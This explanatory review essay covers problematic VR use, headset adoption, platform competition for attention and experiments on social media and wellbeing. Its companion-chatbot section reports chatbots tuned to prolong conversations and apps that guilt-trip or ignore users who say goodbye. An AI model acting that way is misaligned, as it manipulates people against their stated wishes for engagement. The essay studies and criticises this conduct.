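Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann surveyed VR users online in February and March 2022 to look for problematic use. They recruited people through VR groups on Facebook and Reddit and kept 754 valid responses. The respondents were keen users, averaging 13.4 hours a week in a headset. The questions, adapted from a gaming questionnaire, asked how often in the past six months they had shown each of seven signs of problematic use, such as feeling bad when unable to use VR or neglecting school or work for it.

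The share of people with problematic use depends heavily on the cutoff chosen. The table shows the results alongside those of two earlier studies that Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann use for comparison, a survey of 1,420 gamers and a meta-analysis of social media research.

| Criterion | VR users | Gamers | Social media users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest: all seven signs at least "sometimes" | 1.7% | 3.6% | 5% |
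| Middle: at least four signs "often" | 4.1% | – | 13% |
| Loosest: at least four signs "sometimes" | 20.3% | 44.5% | 25% |

The criteria are worded as in the VR survey, and the studies reached different kinds of people, so small differences between columns mean little. But if headsets were far more addictive than screens, the difference should have appeared in this group, and it did not. The respondents also scored higher on thinking about VR all day and increasing their use than on withdrawal or fights with family. Someone with a new hobby they love might answer the same way.

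People who had bought a headset and stopped using it would not be in these groups, so the survey doesn't show how common problematic use is among all owners. It also describes the headsets and games of early 2022, and one of its results suggests that better ones could be harder to leave. People who felt more strongly that their avatar's body was their own were more likely to meet each of the three criteria, even after the researchers adjusted for hours of use. Presence did not consistently predict problematic use. However, the survey measured each feeling with a single question. It also took place at one point in time, so heavy use may strengthen embodiment rather than result from it.

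In the same data, about 29% of respondents formed a group that mostly used social VR platforms such as VRChat, where people meet as avatars. They spent long hours on these platforms and reported strong presence and embodiment (the sense of inhabiting a body). On a scale of problematic use from 7 to 35, they scored 4.1 points higher than a group of gamers who felt little presence, while gamers who felt strong presence scored only 1.7 points higher than that group. But when Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann compared people with similar hours and embodiment, those who preferred social platforms were at no greater risk of problematic use than gamers, and by the strictest criterion they were at lower risk. The extra risk therefore seems to come with long hours and embodiment rather than socialising as such.

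Some people sleep in their VR headsets. Zheng, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Facing the Illusion and Reality of Safety in Social VR*, collected about 18,000 posts from Twitter and Reddit and found discussion of users who regularly spend the night on social VR platforms, although a headset makes it hard to turn over and a cable can wind round the neck. Some do it to fall asleep among friends, others to escape a noisy home. The posts can't show how common this is, but they do show that total hours can be a poor measure of compulsive use, since eight hours asleep in company and eight hours of compulsive play would look much the same.

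Reviews of the literature provide less evidence than their size suggests. *The Dual Impact of Virtual Reality* (Bojić, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 193,218 documents to 44 relevant papers. About half linked features such as immersion and personalisation to VR addiction, while the rest described using the same features in therapy, including treatment for addiction. Many of the papers discussed the risk of addiction but few had measured it, so their number mainly shows what researchers are writing about.

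### Whole days in a headset

Headsets can take up most of someone's free time only if that person can tolerate wearing them for that long. Steinicke and Bruder (2015), in *Im Selbstversuch 24 Stunden in der virtuellen Realität*, tested an extreme case with a single participant, who spent 24 hours in VR in two-hour sessions with ten-minute breaks. The experiment showed that one willing person can do this, but not whether many others could or would want to.

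Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues ran a larger test (*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, 2022). Sixteen people did their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in a Quest 2 headset, and for another five at a desk with a similar screen and the same keyboard. Half started with the headset. The table gives their average ratings in VR relative to the desk.

| Measure | Change in VR |
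|---|---|
| Eye strain | +48% |
| Frustration | +42% |
| Perceived workload | +35% |
| Anxiety | +19% |
| Wellbeing | −20% |
| Perceived productivity | −16% |
| Absorption in the task ("flow") | −14% |

Two people dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea and anxiety. Those who continued seemed to adapt a little, and their eye strain fell faster over the week than when they worked at the desk. The researchers copied an ordinary office to make the comparison fair, so participants got the drawbacks of a headset with few of its attractions. Office work is also a poor guide to games, because people will put up with some discomfort to play them.

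The ten Vision Pro owners interviewed in 2025 had all kept using an expensive device for at least six months and had volunteered to talk about it, so they represent the upper end of what people do and tolerate. Four wore the headset for at least five hours every day, and some of them for up to eight. Two were using it for much longer than they had expected when they bought it, and one, who had given up her television for it, was watching much more than before. Six had grown used to the weight. One still got a headache after an hour, and another sometimes argued with his wife because he would not switch on the outer display that shows the wearer's eyes.

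Many others feel discomfort much sooner. *Immersive virtual reality in learning physics* (2026), a review of teaching with headsets, reports that blurred vision, dizziness and motion-related discomfort often begin after 15 minutes or more and shorten the sessions. In one trial covered by *Apple Vision Pro* (2026), a review of studies of that headset, 3 of 25 people had eye strain after sessions that averaged 14 minutes. A phone causes none of this, fits in a pocket, and can fill a two-minute wait. In one of the online comments that Biener and colleagues collected in 2024, the writer complained that putting on the Vision Pro felt like too serious a commitment. Having to put on a headset makes a person decide to begin, much as the stopping points that infinite scroll removed made people decide whether to continue.

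### The headset business in late 2026

Meta has spent more than any other company on the idea that people will live partly in virtual worlds, but it is now slowing its work on VR. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that revenue at Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, fell by 6% to $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets. The division brought in about 0.7% of Meta's revenue that quarter and lost $4.13 billion. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", and would put AI first.

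Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, has largely moved to the phone. In March 2026 Meta decided to remove it from headsets, then partly reversed the decision a few days later so that older worlds would stay available, according to Luna (2026) in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*. In September the company confirmed that most of Horizon Worlds would move to a new app, Horizon Create, in which people build and play phone games with AI tools. By November some users of the existing Horizon app saw a shop for VR games instead of its feed of worlds.

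*Meta: Quest In-App Purchases Now Bring More Revenue Than Paid Apps* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, from January to September 2026, in-app purchases brought in more revenue on the Quest store than sales of paid apps did. A developer who sells a game for $30 earns the same whether the buyer plays for two hours or two hundred. One who gives the game away and sells costumes inside it needs players to keep coming back, so the headset business is developing the same financial interest in engagement as the companies that run recommender feeds.

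The hardware is also getting lighter. Meta (2026) has announced VR glasses that weigh about 100 grams and promises that people can "comfortably wear" them "for hours". They connect by cable to a separate computing unit and go on sale in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. Herrera (2026), in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*, presents them as a challenge to Apple. Output Lag thinks that Meta's slower pace leaves room for Valve, a games company with its own headset, the Steam Frame. If the glasses are as comfortable as Meta says, people will no longer take them off because of their weight. But most people still won't buy them at this price, and a lighter frame does not prevent motion sickness, which comes from seeing movement that the body does not feel.

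For now, headsets compete only weakly for most people's evening time. The more immediate change is in what software can show on the screens people already own.

### From choosing content to making it

A recommender can offer only what somebody has already made. If the driver would most enjoy a film about the restoration of the model of bus he learned to drive in, and nobody has made one, he gets the closest match in the catalogue. A system that generates video could make that film for him. The generative recommenders at Kuaishou don't do this, because they generate the codes of videos that already exist.

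Such a system would repeat the same cycle as a feed. It would turn the driver's history into a description of a clip, generate the clip, show it to him, log how long he watched, and adjust the next description. It could also vary one thing at a time, for example by keeping the bus and changing the narrator's voice. That would let it measure what kept him watching far more precisely than it could with other people's videos, which differ in many ways at once.

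When a feed recommends an existing video, it can draw on the responses of thousands of people who have already seen it. A system that generates a clip for one person has to judge it by its resemblance to other clips, because nobody has seen it yet. The platform must also pay to generate the clip, whereas an amateur's video costs it only storage and delivery. Generating a video for a single viewer makes commercial sense only if the extra viewing earns more than the video costs to generate, and popular human-made videos are hard to beat.

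The first large AI video feeds selected clips for each user but did not generate them for each user. Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched its Sora app within days of each other in September 2025. In both, people typed descriptions, the software produced short clips, and the clips went into a feed that others could scroll through. This made videos much cheaper to produce and gave the ranking system more to choose from, but a person still prompted each clip, and anyone could potentially see it.

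### Companion chatbots

Text is cheap enough to generate for a single reader. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character, already do this. Each reply depends on what the user has just written, so no other user will see the same conversation.

Companies can optimise chatbots directly for engagement. Irvine and colleagues (2023) did this on Chai, a companion app, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the second model scored highest. In tests on live users, conversations grew longer and more people came back.

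The method ranks draft replies the way a feed ranks items. Suppose the driver writes that he has quarrelled with his brother. One draft suggests that he ring his brother in the morning, and the model estimates a 50% chance that the driver will reply to it. Another asks what his brother said and scores 80%, so the app sends that one. It may be the kinder reply, since people often want to talk before they want advice. But the score would be the same if the question only kept him going over the quarrel until midnight, and selecting for longer conversations gives no weight to whether he rings his brother.

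The conflict is clearest when a user says goodbye, because the user has then stated what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded to farewells. Many of the replies discouraged the user from leaving by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, which the researchers attributed to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

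In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a manipulative reply to a user's goodbye raises the chance that the user's impulsive side will continue the conversation, without making the conversation more valuable. The company can measure the gain the same day, but the loss may not appear for months, so a short A/B test would tend to favour such replies. De Freitas and colleagues observed the apps from outside, so they could not tell whether someone had designed the replies or the chatbots had learned them from training on human conversation or on engagement.

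It is harder to establish whether time with chatbots makes people lonelier. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in 2025 in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

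That last result does not settle the question, because it comes from the part of the trial that was not random. Participants decided how much to talk beyond a daily minimum, and someone who is becoming lonelier for other reasons has more cause to talk to a machine. The random part allows comparisons between voice and text, or between personal and impersonal topics, but not between having a chatbot and having none, because everybody in the trial had one. To make that comparison, researchers would have to pay some regular users to stop for several weeks, as Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on their phones, and then record whom they talked to instead.

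## Competition between platforms and the limit of the day

The bus driver has TikTok, Instagram and YouTube on his phone, and an hour he spends on one usually leaves an hour less for the others. Competition for that hour can make all three apps harder to stop using, even if nobody at the companies wants that.

Suppose one company tests a feature that starts each video without a tap. Users stay 1% longer, so the company keeps it. The test counts only minutes in the company's own app, so it can't show whether the extra time came from a rival app, sleep or housework. If it came from a rival app, the company that runs that app sees its minutes fall, looks for the reason and copies the feature. Both apps then get roughly as many minutes as before, but neither company can drop the feature without losing users. A company that loses users also loses advertising income, data for training its recommender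 and, eventually, the people who make its videos.

### How short video spread

TikTok's format fills the screen with one video at a time and plays it automatically. Instagram launched its version, Reels, in 2020, and YouTube followed with Shorts. Instagram began as a photo-sharing app, but Reels now account for half of all time spent on it, according to the research firm EMARKETER. Meta is also developing a Reels app for televisions, where it would compete directly with YouTube. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* that in India, now Meta's largest market, the company has tested a Facebook feed that puts Reels first.

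The companies then compete on how well they rank the videos. The gains in time spent that Meta reported for late 2025 continued in 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said that total time on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, largely because of recommendations. Video time on Facebook rose 9%. The largest single ranking improvement Meta had released for Reels raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%, so the yearly growth probably reflects many changes.

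Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports that ranking changes raised time on Reels by more than 4% in the third quarter. One change was a model that ranks Reels as a sequence instead of one by one. Time per Instagram user reached a record, so the growth no longer depended only on new users.

These figures don't show how much of the time came from TikTok or YouTube, whose engineers are improving their ranking too. They also don't show whether Instagram became more useful or only harder to leave, and competition affects users differently in those two cases.

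### When competition makes apps worse

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn money in proportion to the time a user spends on them. Each platform first chooses how habit-forming to be. The user sees this, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them. A more habit-forming platform is worth less to her overall, but once she has joined, she gets more from each extra minute there, so she spends longer on it.

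In one of their illustrations, a user who spends time a on a platform with habit-forming strength d gets

1 − e^(−(a − d))

from it, and each unit of time costs her 0.5 because she could have used it elsewhere. The strength d works like time that no longer counts. If d is six minutes, her first six minutes on the app only bring her back to where she would have been without it.

In this example, one unit of time is two hours. The user has one hour to spare and two apps to choose from. A useful app has a d of zero, and a habit-forming one has a d of six minutes. Each cell shows the minutes that apps A and B receive, then the user's net benefit multiplied by 100.

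| | B is useful | B is habit-forming |
|---|---|---|
| A is useful | 30 and 30; benefit 19 | 27 and 33; benefit 15 |
| A is habit-forming | 33 and 27; benefit 15 | 30 and 30; benefit 11 |

A and B each get three more minutes by being habit-forming, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose the habit-forming design and end up with 30 minutes each, the same as if neither had, while the user loses eight of her 19 points. They stop at six minutes because, if either went further, she would drop it and spend the whole hour on the other.

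She would be better off with a single app that had no rival. She would spend the full hour on it even if it were purely useful, so the owner would gain nothing by making it habit-forming, and her benefit would be 14.

The result reverses when she has more time. With two hours to spare and one useful app, she would stop after 83 minutes. The owner can get the other 37 by making the app more habit-forming, and can keep making it more so until she is no better off than without it. Two rival owners can't go as far, because she can leave either app for the other.

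| Time to spare | One app: strength and benefit | Two apps: strength and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0 minutes; 14 | 6 minutes; 11 |
| Two hours | 37 minutes; 0 | 20 minutes; 7 |

Competition therefore harms the user when her time is already full, because the platforms can grow only by taking minutes from each other. It helps her when there is spare time to capture and the threat that she will leave restrains the platforms. Under a further technical condition, adding enough platforms has the same effect as shortening her evening, because either change leaves less time for each platform.

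Ichihashi and Kim also consider what happens if making an app more habit-forming costs money. When the cost is high enough, competition makes apps more habit-forming no matter how much time the user has. The platforms would then earn more if they all accepted a limit, because each spends money to win minutes that its rivals win back.

A cap on the user's total time, set at the right level, would make a single platform purely useful, but rival platforms would still compete for shares of the time allowed. A separate cap for each platform would remove the incentive to make apps habit-forming. No user would cap her own time to improve the apps, because one person's limit doesn't change how a company designs an app for everyone. Charging a flat fee would also remove the incentive to form habits. But if her total time is fixed and the platforms compete, the user is better off with free apps, because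 she loses more from the fees than from the habit-forming design.

The model depends on the assumption that whatever holds attention also lowers quality. If a feature makes an app both more valuable and more absorbing, competition to add it benefits users. Better ranking can do both, as can the pages where Instagram and Facebook users now describe in words what they want to see. Meta says these pages have retained over 80% of the people who engage with them.

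The model also assumes that the user knows in advance how each app will affect her and can refuse to join. People who underestimate their own temptation, as participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did, will leave too rarely to restrain the platforms. The threat of leaving is weaker still when a user's friends stay on the app.

A platform doesn't necessarily benefit from restraint when its rivals become more addictive, either. In a worked example in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), Instagram's competitors adopt more addictive content, which lengthens their sessions but makes them worse at attracting new ones. Instagram's best response is to become more addictive too, and the user spends more days on Instagram than before. The example's numbers are invented, so it shows only that this can happen.

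### Five free hours

How close people are to running out of time depends on the length of the day. Someone who sleeps for eight hours, works for eight and spends three on meals and chores has

24 − 8 − 8 − 3 = 5

hours left. Three hours of feeds take up 60% of that, and a fourth hour would bring it to 80%. If feed time grew by 10% a year from three hours, it would fill all five in less than six years. Any further growth would have to come from sleep, work or chores, and well before then it would be cutting into other leisure, including time with other people.

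Days off leave more time for feeds. With two days a week free of work, the same person has 51 free hours a week, and three hours of feeds a day take up 41% of them. People also do two things at once. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026) that social media use and live television viewing both peak at half past eight on Wednesday evenings, which suggests that many people use social media while the television is on. The same report cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that people in the UK consumed over ten hours of media a day in 2024, counting radio, games and print. That is more than twice the five free hours in the example, so much of it must overlap with other media, work or travel.

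People can also use phones at times of day when they rarely watched television. Ofcom finds that television viewing is concentrated in the evening, while online activities are spread more evenly through the day. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* reports that 15% to 24% of the time British children aged 8 to 14 spend on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp falls between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m., depending on the service. The share after 11 p.m. is 4% to 10%. These figures don't measure how much longer the children would have slept without the services.

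### How many hours people spend

British adults spent an average of four and a half hours a day online in 2025, ten minutes more than in 2024, according to Reuters' *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says* (2025). People aged 18 to 24 averaged six hours and 20 minutes, and those aged 65 and over three hours and 20 minutes, according to a summary of the same research by the marketing agency Mediaworks (2025). Adults' time online included banking, maps and messages as well as feeds, but 51% of it went to services owned by Meta or by Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, according to Ofcom's *Online Nation 2025* (2025). Children aged 8 to 14 averaged almost three hours, rising from about two at ages 8 and 9 to four at 13 and 14. YouTube and Snapchat took about half of that time.

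These figures come from software on people's devices, but international comparisons mostly rely on surveys that ask people to estimate their own use. The driver may remember two hours on the sofa but forget a dozen three-minute checks, and he may or may not count YouTube as social media. People also tend to give round numbers, or the number they think they should.

Surveys can get the trend wrong if the amount by which people underestimate their hours changes from year to year. People probably remember an exchange with a friend better than a few minutes of idle scrolling, so a shift from such exchanges to scrolling could make reported hours fall while actual hours stayed level.

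Device logs have their own limitations. Ofcom's figures for children leave out games consoles, and a log can record a video playing when nobody is watching. Changes in method can also make results impossible to compare over time. Ofcom warns in *Children's passive online measurement report 2* that its first and second panels of children are not comparable.

### Has social media peaked?

The best-known evidence of a peak in social media use is a survey analysis by the research company GWI for the Financial Times, covering 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. It found that time on social media had declined steadily since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked* (2025). People aged 16 and over in the developed world averaged two hours and 20 minutes a day at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *New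 data on social media* (2025). The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users. Usage had followed a smooth curve for over a decade, so the fall was not just the end of a temporary rise during the pandemic.

North America is the main exception. Social media use there was still rising, as FlowingData's *Passed peak social media, maybe* (2025) points out from the newspaper's charts, and was 15% higher than in Europe. In Asia-Pacific, use fell faster than in Europe, according to the7stars' *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked*, though time spent in a single app can still be high there, as it is on Kuaishou.

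The same survey found that the share of people who use social platforms to keep in touch with friends, express themselves or meet new people had fallen by more than a quarter since 2014, while more people opened the apps to fill spare time. This shift could make people underestimate their hours more than they used to, so part of the measured decline in hours may not be real.

British viewing data, which don't depend on memory, partly support the idea of a plateau. Time on video-sharing platforms at home rose from 43 minutes a day in 2022 to 51 in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Among 16- to 24-year-olds it fell by eight minutes in 2025, to 82. Ofcom suggests that younger viewers are reaching saturation and that social media, games and other online entertainment are competing for their time. YouTube and TikTok account for almost all the video-sharing time measured, so a teenager who moved from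 TikTok to Instagram would appear in these figures to be watching less.

Meta's record time per Instagram user doesn't contradict a plateau in total time, because the survey ended in 2024 and Meta's figures are for 2026. One company can also gain while the total stays flat. A flat total doesn't prove that users are better off, though. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms competing for each other's minutes do the most harm when the total is flat.

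Television reached a similar level without personalised ranking. British viewing peaked at about four hours per person a day around 2010. In 2025, people in the UK watched four hours and 23 minutes of video a day at home, including two hours and 19 minutes from broadcasters. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes phones and computers, but they suggest that the time spent on streaming and video-sharing has mostly come from television viewing. The table gives Ofcom's figures for 2025 in minutes a day.

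| Age | Broadcasters, live or on demand | Subscription and other streaming | Video-sharing platforms | All video at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 32 | 44 | 82 | 188 |
| 35–44 | 82 | 57 | 52 | 228 |
| 55–64 | 219 | 37 | 36 | 322 |
| 75 and over | 344 | 14 | 12 | 390 |

The totals leave out viewing away from home and most time on Instagram and Facebook, so they understate young people's screen time. Even so, the heaviest viewers are people over 75, who watch nearly six hours a day of programmes broadcasters make for a general audience. Many are retired and have far more than five free hours. The young adults have to fit their six hours and 20 minutes online around study or work, and they still have their phones with them when they are away from the television.

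## Experiments on use, ranking and wellbeing

Suppose the bus driver has been feeling low and suspects that his evenings on TikTok are the cause. Researchers could test this by paying him to stay off the app for a month, or by letting him keep using it but stopping it from choosing videos by how long they will keep him watching. Only the second experiment tests the optimisation, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. If he felt better after a month away, the ranking might have been the cause of his low mood. But the cause might also have been lost sleep or the habit of comparing his life with other people's, and an app with no ranking could lead to both.

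An experiment in which people quit an app for a month can also miss much of the harm from overuse. Suppose someone uses the app from nine to eleven each evening. Each of the first 30 minutes adds one point to his wellbeing, and each of the next 90 takes away half a point. If he quit, he would lose 30 points and save 45, for a gain of 15. If he stopped at half past nine, he would gain 45. The experiment measures only the smaller gain, and could find no benefit from quitting an app that most of its users overuse.

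Both questions need experiments because unhappy people may scroll more, regardless of how scrolling affects them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared its experimental results with estimates from the usual non-experimental methods, which compare heavy users with light ones or follow the same people over time. Those estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

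### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large experiment of this kind, in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The estimates are based on about 1,600 users. Those who deactivated reported higher wellbeing and more time spent with family and friends, as well as more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the experiment they used Facebook less than before and valued it less, which made the researchers suspect that the usual valuations overstate what people gain from the service.

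The 2020 election study was about twenty times larger. Academics ran it with Meta, under an agreement that gave them the final say over the analysis and the text. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

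People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on the three questions combined, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political.

Phone logs from about a quarter of the participants show that leaving Facebook cut time on its app by 37 minutes a day, but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut time on its app by 20 minutes a day and made no clear difference to total app use. The Instagram half of the study therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps on the phone. In 2018, participants had reported a larger shift to offline activities, but they were relying on memory. If the harm comes from feeds in general, an experiment that removes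 one feed and leaves the others will miss much of it.

### How much 0.06 amounts to

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and a gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move the person in the middle from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Comparing this gain with other figures helps to answer the question in the title of Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025).

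The 2020 election study collected the effects in the table for comparison. The last column gives the chance that a random person from the better-off group scores higher than a random person from the other group, where 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Effect (SD) | The middle person moves to | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 | 51.6th percentile | 51% |
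| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 | 52.4th | 52% |
| Seven earlier experiments, weighted average | 0.11 | 54.4th | 53% |
| Average psychological intervention | 0.27 | 60.6th | 58% |
| Being a Republican rather than a Democrat | 0.48 | 68.4th | 63% |

The average effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". This seems negligible compared with the gap between the parties, but larger compared with the strain of the election. Participants in the comparison group felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around polling day than before or after it, and leaving Facebook or Instagram offset about half or more of that drop.

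### Blocking the internet on a phone

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 people aged 18 to 74 to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, according to KQED's *Here's How a Small Break From Your Smartphone Can Boost Your Mood*. Average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 and went back up to 265 afterwards.

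Mood, mental health and attention all improved. Castelo and colleagues put the effect on depression at 0.56, which they describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants and similar to that of cognitive behavioural therapy. It is also nine times the Facebook figure, but the two numbers are on different scales. The Facebook study divided the gain by the spread of people's scores. Castelo and colleagues used a measure called d_z, which divides the average change by the spread of the changes. If scores are equally spread before and after, and r is the correlation between them, the conversion is

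d = d_z × √(2(1 − r)).

People who are gloomier than average in one fortnight tend to be gloomier in the next, so r is usually high. If r were 0.8, an effect of 0.56 would become 0.35, which is still several times larger than the effect of leaving Facebook.

The comparison with antidepressants also makes the phone block look more effective than it should. In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a placebo and expects to get better too, so the published effect is the gain beyond any improvement from expectation. There is no equivalent placebo for losing internet access, so the phone block's measured effect may include improvement from expectation. The journalist Pamela Ferdinand notes that participants knew the study was about smartphone use, which may have affected how they behaved.

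Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app and only a quarter completed the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand reports that those who kept the block on for at least ten days had better mental health and attention than the others before the study began. Comparing the two groups afterwards would therefore attribute some of that existing difference to the block.

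The result still suggests that large cuts in phone use can help people more than giving up one app. It provides little evidence about the effects of engagement ranking, because blocking the internet also removes work email, the news and most group chats.

### Expectation, drop-out and leaving alone

The Facebook and Instagram study handled participants' expectations better than most. Everyone in it gave up their account for at least a week, so both groups thought of themselves as people who had quit. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people who quit for six weeks may expect more from quitting than people who quit for one.

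The study also kept most of its participants. About 10% of the Facebook group and 13% of the Instagram group didn't finish, and people in the long-abstinence groups were two percentage points more likely to finish than the others. Correcting for this in several ways barely changed the results. Selection before the study is harder to correct for. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users to get the study's 19,857 Facebook participants, and the study excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave. That rule probably kept out some people who get a great deal from Facebook and some who find it hardest to stop.

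Short experiments might mislead in either direction. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* argues that people who quit may feel restless for the first few days, as in drug withdrawal, so a three-day break can make a harmful habit look beneficial. But a break can also feel good because it is new, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the improvement lasts.

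Participants also leave while their friends stay, and losing touch with those friends reduces whatever they gain. A whole group that left together might gain more. The closest evidence comes from Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses got access at different times. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), as summarised by Allcott and colleagues, estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 40% larger than the improvement individuals got from leaving in 2020.

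That comparison is loose, because students in 2004 differed from adults in 2020 and the website changed in between. Facebook had no news feed when those students used it, so engagement ranking did not cause the harm to them.

### Why reviews of the experiments disagree

Several teams have pooled the smaller experiments and reached opposite conclusions. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 and found an average effect no different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that he had ignored how long people stayed off social media. They reanalysed his data and concluded that the interventions help. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), an essay defending the book *The Anxious Generation*, likewise argues that reductions lasting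 several weeks consistently improve mental health.

*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments in which people gave up social media completely, for between one day and nearly a month. Longer breaks did not work better, which counts against duration as the explanation. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports that the breaks had no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life, and that four-week breaks did no more than one-week breaks.

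The newest review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 preprint, finds the opposite on both counts. It pools 35 experiments with a total of 7,160 people, and most of the experiments lasted one to three weeks. Limits on social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.22 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.19 and stress by 0.15, and raised wellbeing by 0.36. Longer limits were associated with larger effects on depression.

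The reviews may disagree partly because the 2025 one covers total abstinence, while the 2026 one covers any limit that lasts at least a day. If the first half-hour on an app does people good and the rest does them harm, cutting down should help more than quitting, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement. The studies in the 2026 review also differ so much that its averages don't describe any particular intervention. For wellbeing, the plausible range runs from 0.10 to 0.63.

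The review's averages may also be too high. It must have left out the study of Facebook and Instagram, which had about 31,000 people at the end, over four times as many as the review's 35 experiments combined. This is probably because the review requires that the comparison group be free to use social media as normal, which Meta's participants were not in the first week. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the most precise evidence available. Results from small experiments vary widely. Among the earlier ones that Allcott and colleagues collected, a study of 151 people found an effect of 0.02 and a study of 140 found 0.47. If journals are more likely to publish studies that find larger effects, an average of small studies will overstate the effect.

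The pooled results also come mostly from students. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 trials, whose participants had a mean age of 23 and were 70% female.

### Changing the ranking while people stay

In experiments on ranking, people keep using the service while researchers change what it shows them. Most designers of these experiments were worried about politics, so they usually measured wellbeing as a secondary outcome or not at all.

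In another part of Meta's 2020 election project, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. This is weaker evidence in favour of engagement ranking than it looks, because a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often and so may replace one set of irritating posts with another.

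Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with a ranking based on what users said they wanted. Stray and colleagues report that users in the study felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets the platform had recommended. The study comes close to testing the effect of optimising for engagement, but it measures how people feel about single posts, and someone can be annoyed by several posts and still have a good week.

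Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own feeds. William Brady's team randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one made toxic posts and people who post constantly less prominent. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post or share differently.

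After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, which suggests that a feed built for engagement is not necessarily the one people like best. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) supports this with the finding that when people ranked posts by their own chosen values, the resulting order had no correlation with the order in their engagement feed. But enjoying an app more is different from being happier, and the account of the Bluesky experiment includes no result for general wellbeing.

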